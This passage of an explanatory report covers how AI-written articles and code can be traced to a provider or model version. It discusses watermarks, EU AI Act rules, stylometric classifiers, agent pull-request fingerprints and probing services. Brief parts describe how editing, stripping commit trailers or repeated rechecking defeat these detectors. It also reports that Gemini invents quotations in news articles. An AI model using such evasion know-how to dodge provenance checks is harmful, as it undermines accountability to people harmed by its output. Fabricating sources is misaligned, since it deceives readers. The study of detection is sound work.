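The tournament picks each word exactly as often as the model would have when averaged over all possible keys, but a provider keeps the same key for many conversations. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, warn that guarantees about a single response can give a false sense of security about quality, since people usually exchange many messages with a model.

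According to Anthropic's account, Google DeepMind tested whether watermarking lowers quality by serving a watermarked model to part of the traffic of Gemini, its chatbot, and comparing the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those of the ordinary model. There was no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. These results are good evidence that the watermark doesn't annoy users, but they don't show how often the detector finds the mark or how often it is wrong, which is what the accountant needs to know.

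OpenAI has published some detection rates for its watermarking method, textGrain. OpenAI says the software prepares several adjusted sets of probabilities for the next token, which average to the model's original probabilities. The key selects one set, and the model draws the token at random from it. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%. As the title indicates, editing can prevent most of these detections.

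Detection rates were lower in a test across languages. OpenAI wrote 500 prompts in English, translated them into the other 23 official languages of the EU, and measured how often its detector recognised the responses. At the same false-positive rate, detection ranged from 69.0% in Spanish to 42.2% in Romanian. OpenAI can strengthen the watermark in languages where detection is weaker, and its tests showed that doing so improved detection. Without that adjustment, the detector would have been more likely to miss the watermark than to find it if ChatGPT had written the false article in Romanian.

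### Code and other text with few free choices

A watermark needs places where the model could reasonably have written something else. In Anthropic's example, a sentence names Isaac Newton's most famous work and has reached the word *Principia*, so the next word has to be "Mathematica". The watermark can't change that word without introducing an error.

Code has many such places. In the login function, the programming language's grammar and the names of existing variables and library functions determine many of the tokens. Suppose that, as a result, only 30% of the tokens are green, compared with 45% in the earlier example. A 200-token function would have about 60 green tokens and a z-score of 1.6, below the threshold of 2.33. The average score would reach the threshold at about 400 tokens, but about half of the functions of that length would still fall below it.

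Anthropic says the watermark can still affect arbitrary choices within code, such as the wording of comments. The shop owner may have a better chance of detecting it in the prose around the function, such as a long pull-request description or a page of documentation, because prose gives the model far more freedom than code does. A watermark there would only be evidence that a model helped with that text, but it would give the shop owner a reason to ask the contributor about the function too.

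As with code, the watermark may be hard to detect in text that Claude has only proofread. When Claude corrects someone's punctuation and otherwise returns the same words, it makes very few choices of its own, and Anthropic says the corrections may be too few to register. Stan (2026) writes in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that the watermark covers anything the model touched, including a grammar fix, which overstates what a detector could find.

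A translation, however, carries a full watermark because the model chooses every word. Suppose the website's owner invented the accusations and the quotations, wrote the article in French, and asked Claude to translate it. The detector could correctly find Claude's watermark in the English article even though every lie in it came from a person. To blame Claude for the harm, the accountant would need a separate argument, for instance that Claude should have refused to translate the article.

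Settings can also weaken a watermark. At a temperature close to zero, the model nearly always writes its highest-scoring token, so the tournament usually has only copies of that token to choose from. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, may not reliably produce watermarked text when a customer changes the temperature or either of two related settings. A business that lowered the temperature to get more consistent answers could unintentionally remove the watermark.

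### What a detected mark identifies

A detector can recognise only the pattern its own key produces. Anthropic's key helps estimate how likely Claude is to have written part of a text. If the result is negative, the text may have come from a person, another company's model or a Claude model whose watermark didn't survive.

In practice, a positive result identifies the developer rather than the specific model. By early December 2026, Anthropic listed 19 models that support text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. It describes the detector as checking for "a supported Claude mark" and doesn't mention any way to tell the models apart. The article's date would shorten that list, but seldom to one model.

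OpenAI's text detector likewise reports only whether it found a watermark. The company's image tools can report more. OpenAI's *Content provenance* gives a sample result for an image whose metadata (information stored in the file alongside the picture) includes the issuer, the model "gpt-image" and the time of creation to the second. The sample's watermark entry leaves the model blank. The metadata doesn't identify the version either, because OpenAI has released more than one model whose name begins with "gpt-image".

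This could still be useful to the accountant if the article has an illustration. Anyone can upload an image to OpenAI's public checking page, and if the website's owner left the metadata intact, the result may give a date and a model. Those details would apply only to the picture, but the owner might well have used the same company's chatbot for the text.

For open-weight models, a watermark may not even identify the developer. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies running the same open model, such as one from DeepSeek, each adding a watermark with its own key. A detected watermark would identify the company that ran the model. To check one social media post, a reader would have to try a hundred detectors.

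Song and Shahabi define more exactly what a detector should find. They imagine that a provider keeps a ledger of every prompt and response, which nobody can alter. A perfect attribution test would search this ledger for the text and assign the text to the provider only if it matched a recorded response closely enough. They treat a watermark as a substitute for that search and judge it by how often it gives the same answer.

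Designers of watermark detectors normally promise a low rate of false positives only for text written without any influence from the watermark's key. Song and Shahabi consider this promise too narrow because people now come across watermarked text all the time. For example, a reporter might quote three paragraphs of Claude's output in an article about chatbots. The detector may react to the quotations, and a careless reader of the result would conclude that Claude wrote the article. Someone could also copy a watermark deliberately to blame another company's model.

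### Marks that could name the version

A provider could give each model version its own watermark key, so that the watermark identifies the version. The detector would test the text against every key to see which one, if any, matches.

Each extra key tested adds another chance of a false match. Suppose a provider tests a human-written article with 40 independent keys, one for each of its model versions, and each test has a false-positive rate of 1%. The chance that all 40 tests come back negative is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so the article has about a 33% chance of falsely matching at least one version.

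The provider can correct for this by lowering each key's false-positive rate to 0.025%, which brings the chance of any false match back to about 1%. With a green-list watermark, this raises the threshold from 2.33 to about 3.5, and the text has to be about 2.2 times as long to reach it. This hardly matters for a long article. In the earlier example with 90 green tokens, the right key would score 6.5, while nearly all of the other 39 would score between −3 and 3. The higher threshold mainly makes detection harder in short texts and code, which already carry weak watermarks.

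Alternatively, the provider could keep one key and encode a version number in the watermark. Designers call this a multi-bit watermark, and the number is its payload. Each bit is a 0 or 1, so five bits can distinguish only 32 versions. Forty versions need six bits, which can distinguish up to 64.

In a simple design, the software assigns each token to one of the six bits. It divides the vocabulary into two equal lists, and favours one list if the bit is 0 and the other if it is 1. The detector works out each bit by counting which list supplied more tokens. A text of 200 tokens has only about 33 tokens for each bit, so a few unlucky choices can change the answer. If the model picks from the favoured list 65% of the time, the chances of reading the whole version number correctly are roughly as follows:

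| Length of text | Tokens for each bit | Chance of reading all six bits correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 17 | 53% |
| 200 tokens | 33 | 79% |
| 400 tokens | 67 | 96% |

More elaborate designs that can correct errors have done considerably better. Wenjie Qu and colleagues reported in 2024 recovering a 20-bit message exactly from 97.6% of 200-token texts, compared with 49.2% for an earlier method. These were laboratory tests on unedited text, and code would be harder.

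Twenty bits would be more than enough to identify a model version. Six could give the version and the other 14 the date, since 14 bits can distinguish 16,384 days, or almost 45 years. The date would help with short-lived faults like the one in GPT-4o.

Including a version number in a watermark raises little privacy concern, because the number would be the same for everyone who used that version. It wouldn't break Anthropic's promise that its watermark contains nothing that could identify a user, an organisation or a chat. A more serious objection is that every extra bit takes up some of the text's limited room for a signal, and providers may prefer to use that room to make the basic watermark easier to detect.

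### What the law requires

Developers are adding watermarks largely because of the European Union's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that AI generated or manipulated it. The duty began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, systems on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

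Six independent experts drafted the code, which came out on 10 June 2026. Companies can choose whether to sign it, but Article 50 binds them either way. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to comply. A company that doesn't sign has to show that its own measures are good enough.

For most content, the code requires at least two kinds of marking, such as a watermark and signed metadata. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final text, explains that one kind is enough for free-form text, because plain text can't carry metadata. Providers must watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. OpenAI says the code doesn't require watermarks in code snippets, so a provider could comply fully and leave the login function unmarked.

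Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, explained the threshold by saying that watermarking makes writing worse only in very short texts. Uuk also reports that the drafters discussed the figure with major providers. Watermarks are also harder to detect in short texts. But 150 words is enough for a false review or a defamatory post, so some of the text most likely to harm a third party falls outside the rule.

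The code leaves two other measures optional, and either could help identify a version. One is logging, in which the provider records each piece of content its system generates. The other is fingerprinting, in which the provider stores a short descriptor of an output so that it can recognise it later. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the code gives little detail on how either should work in practice. According to Freshfields, the first draft would have required both measures "where necessary".

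Neither firm mentions a duty to identify the model version in its account of the code. The detection tool must let people check whether content came from the provider's AI system, and a system such as ChatGPT contains many versions. A provider can therefore comply by using one key for all its models. The Commission says the code adds no obligations beyond those in the Act.

California's AI Transparency Act comes closer. It requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, including the AI system's name and version number where feasible. The law is already in force for providers with at least one million users, according to Indicator, a publication that tested the resulting detection tools. But it doesn't cover text, so it can't help with the article or the login function.

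### Who marks text and who can test it

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the part of the European code for providers. The European Commission names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. Its list doesn't include xAI or DeepSeek. Signing the code is a commitment to mark text, and the companies differ in how widely they do so:

- **Anthropic** watermarks text from its supported models worldwide, including text from Claude Code and from the cloud services that resell Claude. It began with new models in August 2026 and has since added older ones.
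- **Google** has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*.
- **OpenAI** watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the EU. Customers who use its models through the API can turn the watermark on anywhere in the world, but they have to choose to do so.

These differences limit what a negative result can show. If the website's owner lives in Canada and used ChatGPT, the article would have no watermark even if nobody had edited it. The same is true if the owner used Claude in June 2026, before Anthropic started marking text.

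The accountant also can't run the tests. Anyone with the key could build a detector, but providers keep their keys secret, partly because someone with a key could keep editing a text and rechecking it until the watermark disappeared. Instead, they let approved organisations submit text to a detector. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for organisations such as regulators, police forces, news organisations, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and for some businesses that need to check their own output. OpenAI accepts applications from research and academic institutions and similar bodies, and treats other applications as out of scope.

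It is unclear how well such narrow access fits the code. Freshfields says that detection tools must in principle be free, and that news organisations, fact-checkers and civil society groups must always get free access with no volume limits. But PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, says the code restricts less reliable methods to specialists and gives detecting watermarks in free-form text as an example. OpenAI defends its caution similarly in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, describing text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

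*Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* (Byrne, 2026) quotes Aaronson, who worked on watermarking at OpenAI, as "gratified" that the law passed but "disappointed" that the public still has no effective detection tools.

For now, the accountant's best option is to find a newspaper or fact-checking organisation that has access to Anthropic's detector and is willing to test the article. If the result is positive, the accountant's lawyer will know which company to contact. If it is negative, the accountant could next look for a university researcher with access to OpenAI's detector, and then for someone who can test for Google's watermark.

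This search should become easier in 2027. The code gives providers until 2 February that year to make their watermark detectors work together, so that people no longer have to try each one in turn. Providers could, for example, set up a shared service that passes a text to the right detector, or a group of companies could run one detector jointly. The accountant would then find out more quickly which company's watermark the article carries, but would learn the model version only if the company had put it into the watermark.

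## Inferring the model from style in prose and code

Stylometry means inferring who or what wrote a text from measurable habits of style. It is much older than language models, and scholars have long applied it to anonymous works such as the *Federalist Papers*. Because a stylometric test needs only the text, while a watermark test also needs the developer's key, the accountant could arrange one without any company's permission, even if the article came from a model that adds no watermark.

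Like human writers, models have stylistic habits, because different weights make different words more likely. One model may write "however" where another writes "but", or put a heading above every other paragraph. No single habit identifies a model, since other models and many people share it, so stylometry has to combine many weak clues.

### The features that carry style

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) measured how often different kinds of feature identified the model that wrote an answer. They collected answers to 799 open-ended prompts, using one model from each of eight families, so random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. They then repeated the test after removing the answers' opening and closing words, layout, capital letters and punctuation.

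| Features | Examples | Full answer | Stripped answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout and structure | Headings, lists, number of paragraphs, punctuation | 52% | 26% |
| Vocabulary and grammar | Variety of words, sequences of parts of speech | 61% | 50% |
| Exact wording | Words, pairs of words, strings of three to five characters | 80% | 68% |
| Meaning | An embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's content | 66% | 51% |
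| All of these together | | 81% | 67% |

Exact wording alone did almost as well as all the features combined. It also remained fairly accurate after the stripping, whereas layout features lost half their accuracy.

The layout of an answer can be strong evidence of which system wrote it. Żatuchin (2026), in *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*, trained software to identify which of five commercial systems had answered a question about brands and companies. The software was right 97.8% of the time using only the first 800 characters of an answer. A simpler version that used only 24 formatting statistics was right 95.8% of the time. Hiding the brand names made almost no difference, so the software was not relying on which products each system recommended. But someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into a website may lose the bold type, bullet points and original quotation marks,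 so the accountant's page probably has little of this evidence left.

Accuracy also depends on the task. Modarres and colleagues tested 200 prompts of five types after training on other prompts. They identified the right model for 95% of arguments and pieces of advice and 88% of creative texts, but only 36% of rewritten texts and 39% of texts that combined sources. As with watermarks, there is less evidence in the text when the model has fewer free choices. The accountant has a better chance of identifying the model if the website's owner typed one line and let it compose the whole article than if the owner supplied a draft.

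### Training a classifier

Most attribution software is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones. A researcher who wanted to test the article this way would:

1. Collect many texts from each candidate model, preferably news articles of a similar length.
2. Convert each text into numbers, such as how often each pair of words occurs.
3. Train the classifier, which adjusts a set of weights until the right model usually gets the highest score.
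4. Measure its accuracy on texts that it did not see in training.
5. Run it on the disputed article.

Logistic regression, a simple and common method, scores each candidate model with a weighted sum of the text's features. If a model uses a phrase more than the other candidates do, the phrase gets a positive weight for that model. The software then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which language models also use for tokens. With two candidates, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring model a probability of 73%, assuming one of the two wrote the text. Larger classifiers use neural networks that learn their own features from the text, but they also choose among the candidates in their training data.

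A classifier also learns any accidental difference between the training texts. In one part of Żatuchin's collection, 83% of the answers from Gemini 3 Flash stopped mid-sentence because the collecting software had limited their length. A classifier could have learned that unfinished answers come from Gemini, so Żatuchin cut every answer to 800 characters. Even so, the classifier failed badly on a group of answers collected with web search switched on, often with a request for sources, and recognised none of the 120 answers from Grok in that group.

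This is a practical problem for the accountant. A university researcher would probably collect samples through a developer's API, with no system prompt or web search. The website's owner probably used a chat window, where a system prompt and web search may affect the writing. The classifier could be highly accurate on the researcher's samples and still misidentify the model that wrote the article.

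Closely related models are harder to separate than models from different companies. Modarres and colleagues tried to distinguish between pairs of Meta's Llama models. Using all the features, they picked the right one between 61% and 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The hardest pair was two sizes of Llama 3.1, and models from different generations were often easier to tell apart.

They also trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on mathematics problems, then applied the resulting change to the original weights at gradually increasing strength to make a series of slightly different versions. The further a version was from the original, the easier it was to distinguish from it, but neighbouring versions of the Llama model could be told apart only at close to chance. If a developer releases frequent small updates, each version could therefore be very hard to tell from the next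 by its style, even if one of them has a serious fault.

### Comparing probabilities with ATLAS

Instead of looking for differences between candidates, an investigator can ask how probable the text would be if each candidate had written it. Only the developer can calculate this exactly for a closed model such as Claude, because outsiders don't have the weights. ATLAS, the method that Ko and colleagues propose, uses an imitation of each model family. It works as follows:

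1. The researchers take an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, and leave its original weights unchanged.
2. For each family, they train a small add-on to this model with about 30,000 of the family's texts. With the add-on in place, the model becomes better at predicting the next token in that family's writing.
3. They run the disputed text through the model once with each add-on, and record the probability of every token that actually appears.
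4. For each token, they give every family a score between 0 and 1, depending on how its probability compares with the others.
5. They average each family's scores over the whole text and choose the family with the highest average.

In its basic form, the score of family k for one token is:

r_k = ∏_{j≠k} min(p_k / p_j, 1)

Here p_k is the token's probability with family k's add-on, and the product runs over all the other families. Suppose the next word in the article is "allegedly", and its probability is 4% with the Claude add-on, 2% with GPT's and 1% with Gemini's. Claude's score is 1, because no other family makes the word more probable. GPT's is 2/4, or 0.5, and Gemini's is 1/4 × 1/2, or 0.125. ATLAS repeats the calculation with milder versions of the same ratios and averages the results.

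The limit of 1 prevents a few odd words from deciding the answer. If ATLAS averaged the logarithms of the probabilities instead, a single word that one add-on makes a million times more probable would count as much as about 145 words that each favour another family by 10%. An unusual surname could be such a word. Under ATLAS's scoring, the surname gives its family a lead of at most 1 point, while the 145 words give the other family about 13. In a smaller training run, switching from averaged logarithms to this scoring raised accuracy on new model versions from 78.2% to 82.8%.

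Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on MAABench, a collection of texts of roughly 90 to 220 words from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. They trained it on one version from each family, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and tested it on three later versions from each, up to GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The training texts were news, encyclopedia articles, research abstracts and product reviews. They also tested it on new kinds of text, using patent abstracts and forum questions. Guessing the family at random would be right 20% of the time.

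| Test texts | ATLAS | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar versions, familiar kinds of text | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Familiar versions, new kinds of text | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| New versions, familiar kinds of text | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| New versions, new kinds of text | 74.3% | 65.3% |

Attribution was much harder for new model versions than for new kinds of text. Even a correct result gives only the model family, so ATLAS labels both Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 as "Claude".

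ATLAS's mistakes were also lopsided. On new versions and new kinds of text, it attributed 52.5% of Gemini's texts and 24.2% of GPT's to Claude, while recognising more than 92% of Claude's own. Because each family supplied the same number of texts, at most about 57% of the texts attributed to Claude were actually Claude's. If the accountant's lawyer received "Claude" as the answer for a recent article, that answer would be much weaker evidence than the overall accuracy of 74.3% suggests.

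Researchers could train a separate add-on for each version if they had samples from all of them. They may not need many samples, since ATLAS reached 80.1% on new versions with 1,000 training texts per family. But versions of one model probably resemble each other more than they resemble a rival's models, which would make them harder to tell apart, and Ko and colleagues have not tested ATLAS on that task.

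### Asking a language model who wrote the text

General-purpose models can attempt attribution without special training. Desai and colleagues asked five of them to name the writers of texts from 34 models, without a list of candidates, web access, or writing samples. Before answering, each had to list its observations, quote a passage for each one, and explain which model each observation pointed to.

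The table gives the share of texts for which each model's answer was right.

| Model asked | Exact version | Family | Developer | Developer, for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI texts | Developer, for the other eight companies' texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.7% | 41.0% | 59.9% | 99.8% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.8% | 31.6% | 49.7% | 97.8% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 7.1% | 27.9% | 44.8% | 97.5% | 12.0% |
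| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.1% | 7.9% | 22.6% | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 3.1% | 11.1% | 28.7% | 0.1% |

The three strongest models described the writing of the largest companies in similar terms:

- **GPT** hedges its claims, points out gaps in the evidence and likes aphorisms. It often omits the comma before "and" in a list.
- **Claude** treats opposing views charitably, has a dry wit and ends quietly. It puts spaces around its dashes.
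- **Gemini** stacks up adjectives and clichés, and mixes curly and straight quotation marks. In news articles, it invents named sources and quotations.

The last of these might interest the accountant, because the article contains false quotations. If a model invented them unprompted, they would suggest that the model was Gemini rather than GPT, which tends to leave gaps in the evidence unfilled. But the website's owner might have invented them or told the model to do so. In that case, they would be little help in identifying the model, and the accountant could not tell from their style who was to blame for them.

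### Why the exact version is so hard to name

A company's style persists from one release to the next. Opus 5.5 almost always recognised the developer of texts by GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, even though both models came out after it. This consistency helps identify the developer but makes it easy to mistake the newest version for an older one.

A model can hardly name a version it has had no chance to learn about. Desai and colleagues found that success depended on how long a version had been public. Fable 5.2 named the correct version for 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but almost never for texts from 2026 versions. Its training data runs to June 2026, so it could have learned about some of the newer models, but text that people have labelled with a new version's name probably takes time to accumulate online. The accountant might get a better answer by having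 someone repeat the test a year later with a newer model, though the matter may be over by then.

A researcher could avoid the wait by collecting articles from each likely version now and training a classifier on them. Samples from the right period are worth keeping, because if the developer later withdraws a version, nobody outside the company may be able to collect more.

### When one model writes like another

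Distillation, or training one model on another model's output, is another likely cause of the gap between 99.8% and 35.1% in Fable 5.2's results. Many developers do this, and the new model can pick up the older one's style as well as its abilities, so a test of style may identify the older model instead.

Ko and colleagues checked this with six small models whose makers had openly distilled them from GPT, Claude or Gemini. ATLAS, with only those three families to choose from, attributed between 63% and 94% of each model's texts to the right teacher. The two models distilled from GPT both resembled it, although one used Qwen as its base model and the other used Llama.

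Kimi, a line of models from the Chinese company Moonshot, is the clearest example among widely used models. Fable 5.2 recognised Moonshot as the developer for 93% of texts by Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those by Kimi K2.6. The three strongest models in the test attributed at least 89% of texts by the next release, Kimi K3, to Claude. They made the same mistake with GLM-5.3, a model from another Chinese company, Zhipu. Texts by Grok 4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max were mostly mistaken for GPT's.

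Desai and colleagues note that these confusions fit public reports of distillation. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, among others, of distilling Claude, and Elon Musk has testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. However, resemblance alone doesn't prove distillation, because a model asked to identify an unfamiliar style may name a company it knows. Desai and colleagues think this happened with most of the open-weight models' texts that the detectors attributed to Claude, since the detectors' explanations mentioned few of Claude's distinctive traits. The exceptions were Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. All three detectors found Claude's dry wit in these two models' texts, and much less of it in texts from earlier Kimi and GLM models.

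A short list of candidates makes the problem worse. ATLAS attributed 85% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude when it could choose only among GPT, Claude and Gemini, whereas Fable 5.2, which could name Moonshot, usually did. Ko and colleagues also let ATLAS reject all three families if none of the add-ons predicted a text better than the plain Qwen model. This safeguard is least effective for models that write like one of the candidates. ATLAS rejected 68% and 75% of texts from two models with no reported distillation from those families, but only 0.1% of Kimi K2.6's.

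A distilled model can still have a style of its own. Modarres and colleagues compared three distilled models with their teachers, using samples from both models in each pair, and told them apart 75%, 78% and nearly 100% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. A classifier trained on samples from Claude and Kimi K3 might therefore separate the two where a general-purpose model could not.

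If a test of style attributes the article to Claude, the accountant's lawyer should consider that Kimi K3 may have written it. If the article is long, appeared in November 2026 and shows no sign of editing, but Anthropic's detector finds no watermark, that would be a reason to doubt the attribution. How common each model is also matters, since confusion with Kimi will seldom arise if nearly all website owners in the country use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

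### Style in computer programs

Programmers have recognisable habits too. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, list many that software can measure. In the shop owner's login function, these would include the length of variable names, the choice between `userPassword` and `user_password`, the placement of braces, the number of comments and the depth of nested conditions. Some of these disappear when a program reformats the code. Software can also compare syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program fit together regardless of spacing.

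Bisztray and colleagues asked eight models to write C programs for the same 4,000 tasks, such as sorting a list or connecting to a server. They trained a neural network on 80% of the programs and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 95.4% of the time among five candidates from different companies, and 97.6% of the time when choosing between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. In a 2025 study of JavaScript, Norbert Tihanyi, who also worked on the C study, and colleagues identified the right model for 95.8% of programs with five candidates and 88.5% with twenty.

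These studies identify individual models rather than just model families, but a model's name doesn't always specify its version. For example, OpenAI released several updates under the name GPT-4o.

They also set an easier problem than the shop owner's. The models wrote whole programs from scratch, so they could choose the names and structure. In an open-source library, a model usually adds to code that already has its own conventions, and a good model follows them. The 4,000 C tasks also came from only 300 templates, with changes to details such as the size of a list. If programs from one template appeared in both the training and test data, the network could have learned each model's usual solution to a familiar task, which wouldn't help it attribute an unfamiliar function.

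### Recognising agents from their pull requests

Coding agents have characteristic ways of writing pull request descriptions and commit messages, as well as code. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a classifier to identify the agent behind a pull request, using 33,580 pull requests from OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. It achieved an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines recall, the share of an agent's pull requests that the classifier attributes to it, with precision, the share of those attributions that are correct.

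The score is an average weighted by the number of pull requests, and Codex supplied 65% of them. If each agent counts equally, the average is about 89%. Claude Code supplied only 458 pull requests, and the classifier correctly identified 57% of them and attributed most of the others to Devin.

The classifier identifies only the agent. As with the marks on a commit, a result of "Cursor" would not show the shop owner which company's model wrote the login function.

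*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) later cast doubt on part of the result. It found that trailers, which add lines to a commit message, had distorted the most informative feature, the share of messages with more than one line. Without trailers and similar marks, that share fell from 55% to 2% for Copilot and from 84% to 28% for Devin. The earlier classifier had partly learned to spot signatures rather than style, and the shop owner could have read those signatures directly.

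AgenTag therefore removes trailers, links to tools, standard templates and the agents' names before it measures anything. It still achieved a weighted F1 of 95.7%, so most of the agents have recognisable habits. Copilot, for example, began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", and Codex kept nearly everything short. Removing the marks had a much larger effect on Claude Code, whose F1 fell from 72% to 45% in a test that used only descriptions and commit messages. A contributor who deletes the trailer thus removes much of the evidence that identifies Claude Code, but little of the evidence that identifies Copilot.

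On a more balanced sample of the five agents, descriptions and commit messages alone gave an F1 of 89%, and code alone gave 59%. Adding the code to all the other evidence didn't improve the result. These findings may differ from those of the C and JavaScript studies because those studies used complete programs from known models. The pull requests contained additions to many different projects, and one agent's code may have come from several models. The text of the pull request is therefore better evidence for the shop owner than the faulty function.

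AgenTag can also report that a pull request matches none of the agents it was trained to recognize. Ghaleb tested this by leaving out each agent in turn, and the average AUC was 0.84. This means that, on average, a randomly chosen pull request from the missing agent scored as less familiar than a randomly chosen one from a known agent 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is good enough to choose pull requests for a closer look, but too unreliable to settle a dispute about one of them.

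### Finding agents' commits without a signature

The shop owner may not know whether an agent was involved. Horikawa and colleagues tested how well software can detect an agent's involvement in a single commit. They took about 2.7 million recent commits from their collection of 7.8 million, removed the agents' signatures, and tested their detectors on projects not used in training. The detectors had to separate agents' commits from people's but not name the agent.

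The best detectors had an AUC of 0.859, which sounds close to the results for pull requests. But agents had signed only 5.9% of the commits, and at that share the highest precision was 33.2%. Two out of three commits that the detector attributed to an agent carried no agent's signature. The same detector found about half of the agents' commits. For every 10,000 commits, the results would be roughly:

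| | Detector answers "agent" | Detector answers "human" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's signature (removed for the test) | 293 | 297 | 590 |
| No agent's signature | 590 | 8,820 | 9,410 |
| Total | 883 | 9,117 | 10,000 |

The precision is low mainly because of the base rate, since the detector wrongly flags only about 6% of human commits. With the same error rates, its precision would be about 89% if agents had made half of the commits. Tests on balanced samples can therefore make a detector look far more useful than it would be on a real project. A weighted average can have the same effect. This detector's weighted F1 was 92% because it classified most of the human commits correctly.

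The studies also asked different questions of different material:

| Study | Material | What it identifies | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisztray and colleagues | Complete C programs | Model | Five models | 95.4% accuracy |
| Ghaleb, first study | Pull requests, with signatures | Agent | Five agents | 97.2% weighted F1 |
| Ghaleb, *AgenTag* | Pull requests, without signatures | Agent | Five agents | 95.7% weighted F1 |
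| Horikawa and colleagues | Single commits, without signatures | Whether an agent was involved | Agent or human | 33.2% precision |

Ghaleb's classifiers for naming agents were applied to pull requests already known to be written by an agent, so they only had to identify which one. They could also use a full description and several commits, whereas a single commit may contain only a short message and a few changed lines.

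Horikawa and colleagues' detectors relied heavily on agents' tendency to write more than people do. In a typical project, the median commit message was 73 words long for Claude Code and 10 for a person. When the researchers compared commits of similar size from the same project and month, the AUC for Claude Code fell to 0.60 at best. A detector that relies on length will tend to miss an agent's short commits and flag people who explain their changes carefully.

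The true precision may be somewhat higher than 33.2%, because some of the detector's apparent false positives may be unsigned commits that an agent wrote.

Detection also gets worse when agents are new or their commits change. When the researchers left Claude Code's commits out of the training data, the better of two detectors recognised them with an AUC of only 0.70. The other, which relied on vocabulary and had done best in the main test, fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The AUC for Copilot's commits dropped from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months, as fewer of them carried the text that GitHub adds when it squashes a pull request, but it later recovered.

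Suppose the library resembles the projects in the study. If the detector flags the unsigned commit that introduced the login flaw, the probability that an agent wrote the commit rises from about 6% to about 33%. If the detector doesn't flag it, the probability falls to about 3%. Either result could help the shop owner decide whether to question the contributor about AI tools, but neither would identify the agent or model.

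## Re-running candidate versions to compare their behaviour

Watermark tests and stylometry work on existing text. An investigator can also experiment by giving each candidate version a new request and comparing the results. Such experiments can identify the model behind a live service and show whether one version makes a particular mistake more often than another.

### Identifying a model by questioning it

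A model fingerprint is behaviour that distinguishes one model from others. Asking a chatbot which model it is does not give a reliable fingerprint. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) tested 42 model versions and found only one that correctly stated its exact version. Others named the wrong company. OpenChat 3.5 answered that it was ChatGPT, probably because its makers had trained it on ChatGPT's output.

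A wrong answer can still help if each model tends to give its own wrong answer. LLMmap uses this in three steps:

1. The investigator sends the service eight questions.
2. Software converts each question and answer into an embedding.
3. A small neural network combines the eight results and picks the most likely version.

Pasquini and colleagues chose the eight questions from a pool of about 50, looking for the combination that best separated the models. The pool included questions about the model itself ("Who created you?"), sentences that mix several languages, and harmful requests, which models refuse in different words.

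The network learned from each model's answers under 75 set-ups, with varied temperatures and system prompts. When Pasquini and colleagues tested it on set-ups it had not seen, it identified the right version 95.3% of the time, and about 90% of the time with only three questions. Its lowest accuracy was 84%, for Llama 3 70B, which it sometimes confused with another company's further-trained version of the same model. Users can add a new model without retraining the network by storing a sample of the model's answers. Accuracy for models added this way was about 81%.

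Long system prompts make it harder to identify a model. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) hid 12 models behind 18 system prompts, including ones for shopping and medical assistants, and gave each method 27 candidates to choose from. LLMmap identified the right model only 36.6% of the time when its reference answers came from a general-purpose system prompt. Many services also refuse questions outside their subject, and a filter that does this rejected 133 of LLMmap's 144 attempts.

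AdaptPrint sends the service questions that suit it, such as a product comparison for a shopping assistant. It then gives each candidate the first part of the service's reply to continue, and compares the continuation with the rest of that reply. It also sends the service and the candidates the same follow-up question. In the same test, it identified the right model 80.6% of the time.

### Detecting a silent change

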